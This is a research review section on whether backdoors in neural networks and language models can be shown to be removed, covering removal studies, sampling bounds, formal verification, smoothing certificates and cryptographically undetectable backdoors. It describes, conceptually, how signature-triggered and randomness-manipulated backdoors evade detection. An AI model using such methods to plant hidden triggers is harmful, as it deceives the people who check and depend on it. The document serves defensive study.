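There is little evidence that explanations can confirm that a backdoor has been removed from a language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues explicitly exclude removal from their study. Their scanner relies on the model reproducing poisoned examples, and further training might stop this while leaving the backdoor in place. To rule this out, researchers would have to test the scanner on models from which attempts to remove a backdoor had failed.

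Removal studies usually rely on the attack success rate (ASR) of known triggers. Bouger and colleagues removed one backdoor at a time and measured what happened to the others. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, training the model to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French backdoor. Removing either the upper-case or the lower-case backdoor did the same, but removing the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor barely affected the French one. The two fixed-sentence backdoors survived nearly all removals aimed at other kinds of behaviour, with an average ASR near 100%. Further training on clean text alone did not suppress the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain why removing one backdoor suppressed others.

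Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant their own backdoor and then remove it, in the hope that this also suppresses unknown ones. But the defenders would not know whether the attacker's backdoor was a kind that disappears or a kind that survives.

They also looked for an internal explanation. For each attention head and each of the model's other main components *ℓ*, they measured the average change in activity, *d̄*, that a removal caused on texts with a given trigger. They then compared two removals, *i* and *j*:

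$$\text{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_\ell \big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|$$

A small distance means that the two removals changed the same components by similar amounts. Bouger and colleagues argue that one removal suppresses another backdoor when it changes the model in nearly the same way as a removal aimed directly at that backdoor. This may help explain why removing one backdoor suppresses others, but it cannot verify that a backdoor is gone. Calculating the distance requires the trigger, and the direct removal is the standard because it lowered the ASR. If the direct removal left a residual backdoor, another removal could match it exactly and leave the same residual backdoor.

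TICU, the removal method of Chapagain and colleagues, also trains a text classifier's last hidden layer to produce nearly the same activations with and without the trigger. For models cleaned by other methods, a checker could compare these activations, as well as the output probabilities, with and without the trigger. The same comparison on a never-poisoned model would show how much an added word normally changes the activations.

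Some methods aim to remove a backdoor when its trigger is unknown. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to resist harmful disturbances to its internal activity, removed backdoors better than earlier training did in the models tested. This improvement is not evidence that a particular model is free of backdoors.

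Researchers could test explanation methods directly on language models with intact, partly removed and fully removed backdoors, along with models that were never poisoned. Investigators who did not know which models were which would use probes, features or reconstructed triggers to predict which backdoors would return. The researchers would then briefly retrain each model on a few triggered examples, as Min and colleagues did with image networks, to check the predictions. No published study appears to have done this.

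## What statistical tests and proofs can establish

A test gives a guarantee if the checker can state which triggers and images it covers and how often it would be wrong. The simplest guarantee comes from sampling, which covers one trigger at a time. Mathematical proofs can cover a whole class of triggers, but so far only in small networks.

### Sampling images and triggers

Suppose a checker stamps the trigger on *n* randomly chosen images from other classes and none of them reaches the target class. If the true attack success rate (ASR) were *p*, the chance of this happening would be *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

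$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If no attack succeeds on 3,000 images, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate (ASR) is 0.1%. The sample size also determines how precise a non-zero ASR is. If Hoang measured the 5.52% ASR on all 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images that are not airplanes, the 95% interval runs from about 5.0% to 6.0%. Random variation in the choice of images would then not explain the difference from the 2% expected from a clean network, so the remaining doubt is whether 2% is the right baseline.

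The bound holds only for that trigger and for images like those in the sample. It doesn't cover a dimmer square, or the same square two pixels to the left. A checker can repeat the test for a list of triggers without loosening the bound much. If 100 triggers are tested on 3,000 images each and no attack succeeds, the bound that holds for all 100 at once is about 0.25%.

There are far too many possible triggers to test them all. A 4-by-4 patch of black or white pixels can have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns. It fits into a 32-by-32 image in 29 × 29 = 841 positions, which gives about 55 million triggers. Testing each on 3,000 images would take 165 billion classifications, or more than six months at 10,000 a second. That is barely feasible, but with 256 shades of grey instead of two, there are more than 10³⁸ patterns for every position.

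Testing a random sample of triggers can't show that a backdoor has been removed, because an attacker needs only one trigger that works. If 3,000 random black-and-white patches all fail, the checker can conclude that at most 0.1% of such patches work, which still allows about 55,000 working triggers.

### Proving that no small patch works

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, analyze all the trigger patterns at a given position together instead of listing them. The user chooses a target class, a patch size and a success rate, such as 90%. The method then tries to show that no patch of that size makes the network assign images to the target class at that rate or higher. The patch can have any pixel values and any position, but both must be the same on every image.

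The method draws a small batch of images, usually five, and tries to prove that no single patch works on all of them. For each position, it does the following:

1. It lets the pixels under the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and keeps the rest of the image fixed.
2. It calculates lower and upper bounds on the output of every neuron, layer by layer, that hold for all those pixel values. This is called abstract interpretation.
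3. If the target class's highest possible score is below another class's lowest possible score, no patch at this position works on this image, and the method moves to the next position.
4. Otherwise, it collects the conditions that a patch would have to meet on each image and asks a constraint solver whether one patch could meet them all.

The bounds are always valid but may be too wide. Suppose that two neurons output *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the value of a trigger pixel between 0 and 1, and that the target class's score is their sum. The score is always 1, but bounds that treat the neurons separately allow anything from 0 to 2. If another class always scores 1.5, the attack is impossible, but these bounds don't prove this. Pham and Sun use DeepPoly, which tracks how neurons depend on one another and would find that the score is always 1. It still approximates the bends in activation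 functions with straight lines, so it can't prove that some safe batches are safe.

The last step uses the batch results to bound a patch's success rate. A patch that works on 90% of images works on all five images in a random batch with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If such a patch existed, the method could prove at most 41% of batches safe. It keeps drawing batches until a sequential statistical test shows that the share it can prove safe is above 41%. The result for each batch is proved, but the conclusion about images in general is statistical, with a chosen error rate.

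In Pham and Sun's worked example, this took 95 batches for the digit 0 and 188 for the digit 2. Much of that work comes from their settings, which require the test to distinguish 42% from 40%. A simpler rule would be to draw six batches and accept the network only if all six are provably safe. If a trigger with a 90% success rate existed, the network would have less than a 0.5% chance of passing.

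Pham and Sun only tried to verify networks that classify handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, with patches of 3 by 3 pixels. In a first experiment with 51 networks, they used one fixed set of 100 images and proved 455 of 510 combinations of network and target class safe. These included convolutional networks and one with 1,024 neurons per layer. But the proofs only rule out patches that work on all 100 images, so a trigger that fails on even one of them could go undetected.

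They ran the full method on six small networks. The table shows the four for which it worked best, with batches of five and a success rate of 90%.

| Activation function and hidden layers | Target classes verified | Average time per class |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3 layers of 10 neurons | 10 of 10 | 32 minutes |
| Sigmoid, 3 layers of 10 neurons | 10 of 10 | 47 minutes |
| ReLU, 5 layers of 50 neurons | 10 of 10 | 5.7 hours |
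| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 50 neurons | 9 of 10 | 7.9 hours |

The largest of these has 250 hidden neurons, while ResNet-18 calculates hundreds of thousands of neuron outputs for each CIFAR-10 image. The time needed to compute the bounds grows with the cube of the widest layer's width, so doubling that width can make the computation take eight times as long. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, concludes that formal verification can prove the absence of backdoors within a limited set of inputs but does not yet scale to large models.

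In a network that nobody had poisoned, the method found patches that made it classify at least 80% of images as the digits 2 and 5. A network could therefore fail verification even after its backdoor has been completely removed.

Pham and Sun also searched for triggers in 45 networks trained on poisoned data. The attack worked well in 33 of them, and the search recovered the exact trigger, a white square, in all 33, taking 50 seconds on average. However, they had selected images on which the square worked, and a checker who doesn't have the trigger cannot make that selection. They did not try to verify any network after a backdoor removal. Even a proof at the 90% level would still allow a trigger that works on 80% of images, and lowering the level makes the proof slower.

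### Why the search is hard

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* has two nested parts, a search over positions and patterns and a check over images. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that this structure is unavoidable in general. Ordinary robustness verification asks whether *all* inputs in some region get the right answer. The backdoor question is whether *there is* a trigger such that *all* images carrying it go to the target class:

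$$\exists\,\tau\;\;\forall x:\quad \text{class}\big(f(x \text{ with patch } \tau)\big) = t$$

For patches with a fixed set of allowed pixel values, Wurm shows that this problem is as hard as any in its complexity class, which consists of questions of the form "there is … such that for all …". No method can always answer it with a manageable number of robustness checks, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong. This result concerns the worst case, so the problem may still be easy for particular networks.

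Wurm also shows that a search that allows in-between pixel values can find triggers that no real input could contain. In a small constructed network, the inputs 0 and 1 each switch on a different feature, but 0.5 switches on neither. A search over all values between 0 and 1 finds a "trigger" at 0.5, although none exists if real inputs can only be 0 or 1. This may help explain why trigger inversion finds patterns in clean networks. A proof can safely cover the wider range, because ruling out triggers at every value also rules them out at the permitted ones. But a trigger found by the search should be rounded to permitted pixel values and tested again.

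### Certificates from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces a single classification with a vote over many randomly altered versions of the input. If the winning class leads by enough, no sufficiently small change can overturn the result. A backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the test image, so a certificate against backdoors has to cover both. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a guarantee for text that holds at a stated confidence level: if the change is below a certain size, the smoothed model gives the answer a model trained on clean data would give for the unaltered input.

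Early certificates were very limited. According to Pham and Sun, a 2020 method could certify only two-pixel triggers on a two-layer network with two classes and pixels rounded to 0 or 1, and it greatly reduced accuracy.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends joint certificates to more realistic training methods on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. It borrows tools from differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect a result. One of the training methods, deep partition aggregation, splits the data into *N* parts, trains a separate network on each, and lets the networks vote. A changed training example can affect only one network. Leaving aside changes to the test image, *R* changed examples cannot alter the answer if

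$$p_1 - p_2 > \frac{2R}{N},$$

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the vote shares of the first and second classes. If 70 of 100 networks vote "cat" and 20 vote "airplane", the answer "cat" is safe against 24 poisoned images.

Such certificates cover far fewer poisoned images than ordinary attacks use. By the same formula, even if all 100 networks agree, the vote is safe against at most 49 poisoned images. That is about 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training set, while Hoang poisoned 3%. Using more parts raises the limit but leaves each network fewer training images, and with 100 parts each already has only 500.

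The certificates also require changes to the test image to be small. One set of experiments on digits allowed a total change of 0.2, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Adding a white square of 3 by 3 pixels to a black background is a change of 3 on that scale, so the certificates suit faint triggers better than visible patches.

The paper also acknowledges that its other main training method, which adds noise during training, requires many trained networks to estimate the votes, and that the guarantees can reduce accuracy. A more important limitation for checking a removal is that such a certificate applies only to a training procedure that the defender carries out, not to a finished network from someone else or one that a removal method has changed.

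### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An untrusted supplier may be able to defeat every practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results of this kind. Both rely on cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve.

The first result applies to any classifier, but only when the checker can't look inside it and has to rely on submitting inputs. The attacker adds a component that changes the classifier's answer when the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. Without the key, the checker has no efficient way to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also show how to make these backdoors survive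 further training by gradient descent.

The second result holds even if the checker has all the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer networks than the first. It has one construction for a method that learns from random wave-like features of the input, and another for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons whose weights are random. The attacker uses the normal training procedure and the correct data, and manipulates only the random numbers. Distinguishing the backdoored network from an honestly trained one would require solving problems that cryptographers believe to be hard, such as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points.

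Heatmaps, probes and trigger searches that run in a reasonable time are efficient algorithms, so the second theorem applies to them. No improvement in explanation methods would let a checker recognise these backdoors.

Neither construction has been shown to work unnoticed in an ordinary ResNet whose weights the checker can read. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the theory to a class of deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed. Even a checker with unlimited computing power can do barely better than chance at telling honest networks of this class from altered ones. However, their backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output instead of sending images to a target class.

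Backdoors planted by poisoning alone are easier to deal with in theory. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence only the labels of training examples. If training can teach the network a rule for which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn that rule too. An attacker can't plant a backdoor this way if its rule is too hard to learn from examples.

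Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret was of a kind cryptographers consider hard to learn. The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, as a company would if it found the poisoned part of its own data. It does not show how to obtain such examples from a downloaded network, and it covers learning the trigger rule, not removing the backdoor.

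### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to neutralise a backdoor even if it is impossible to detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Given a suspicious input, their defence runs the network only on other, random inputs and works out the answer from those outputs.

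Suppose the correct answers follow the line *y* = 2*x* + 1, and a backdoor makes the network answer 100 at *x* = 3. The defender instead queries the network at two random points, say 5 and 9, and gets 11 and 19. The line through these answers gives the correct value, 7, at *x* = 3. The attacker may have corrupted a few other points too, so the defender repeats the procedure with new random points and takes the median of the results.

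This is also why smoothing is weak against a hostile supplier. Smoothing relies on the model's outputs for inputs close to the suspicious one, and the supplier can corrupt all of those outputs without noticeably lowering overall accuracy. But an ordinary accuracy test would reveal corruption on a large share of randomly chosen inputs.

For nearly linear relationships with *n* input numbers, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that the final answer for *every* input, including one chosen by the attacker, is almost certainly within a distance *δ* of what a clean reference model would give. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the attacker built the backdoor, but the network must be accurate to within *δ*/(20*n*) on most inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, that is about 1/61,000 of *δ*. A second version reduces this loss of accuracy if the noise in the true labels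 is harmless. A third handles polynomials, but its loss of accuracy grows quickly with their degree.

Another method builds a new model. It works when the correct labels depend mainly on a limited number of strong patterns in yes-or-no inputs, as in small decision trees. The defender uses the suspect network to find which patterns matter, then estimates their strength from fresh, trusted data. The new model is almost independent of the attacker's choices.

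These are the strongest available guarantees that no trigger works, but they depend on knowing the general form of the correct answers. No one knows such a form for photographs, and the proofs also assume evenly distributed inputs. The first approach leaves the backdoor in the network and protects only the answers that pass through the defence.

### Behaviour and influence

Proofs about triggers concern what a network does, not whether the poisoned data still influences it. Research on machine unlearning has developed separate tests for each. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) survey two kinds of test for whether a network has forgotten certain training data: behavioural tests, which examine its answers, and parametric tests, which examine its weights or quantities derived from them. They cite work in which the same model passed one test of forgetting and failed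 another, and warn that a company could report only the tests its model passes.

The strictest standard is exact unlearning. If *A* is the training procedure, *D* the full dataset and *D_f* the data to forget, the new weights *w′* must follow the same distribution as weights trained without that data:

$$w' \sim A(D \setminus D_f)$$

The simplest way to meet this standard is to retrain from scratch. A method that takes less computation is to divide the data into parts from the start, train a separate network on each, and retrain only the affected networks. Scattered poisoning removes most of this advantage. If the data were divided into 100 parts, Hoang's 1,500 poisoned images would probably reach all of them.

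If a company knows which images are poisoned, retraining without them is the clearest way to remove their influence. Retraining guarantees this only for the images the company has identified, and Xu, Xu and Zhu found that even ten poisoned images can raise the attack success rate.

A network's behaviour does not always show whether poisoning has influenced it. Pham and Sun's clean network had working triggers without any poisoning. A network could also pass their verification and still fail the retraining test, because a proof applies only to the current weights. Proving that no small change to the weights would restore a backdoor would be even harder. Wurm shows that even in linear networks, where the usual verification problems are easy, letting the weights vary within small ranges makes verification as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers.

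### Using an explanation to narrow a proof

An explanation could save a verifier time by suggesting which trigger positions to check. A 3-by-3 patch has 676 possible positions in a digit image. If a heatmap highlights one corner, the verifier could check only that position. Pham and Sun note that a user who knows a trigger's shape can supply it to their method, but they don't say how the user would learn the shape, and they didn't test this option. Nobody appears to have used a heatmap, or any other explanation, to choose which triggers a backdoor proof covers.

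A proof that covers only the region a heatmap highlights can be correct and still miss a trigger elsewhere. For example, a proof limited to the hay that Lin and colleagues' heatmap highlighted would have missed the trigger in the corner. It is safer to use the heatmap to decide which positions to check first. If one of them has a working trigger, the search can stop early. Otherwise, the verifier checks the remaining positions.

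Statistical testing is more promising for named features than for pixels. The "time to live" feature that Høyheim and colleagues' explanation singled out in network traffic has only 256 possible values. After the removal, a checker could try all 256 on each of 3,000 randomly chosen malicious records that the network identifies correctly. If no value made the network label any of them "benign", the checker could say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of such records are open to an attack through that feature. A trigger in any of the other 120 features would need its own test.
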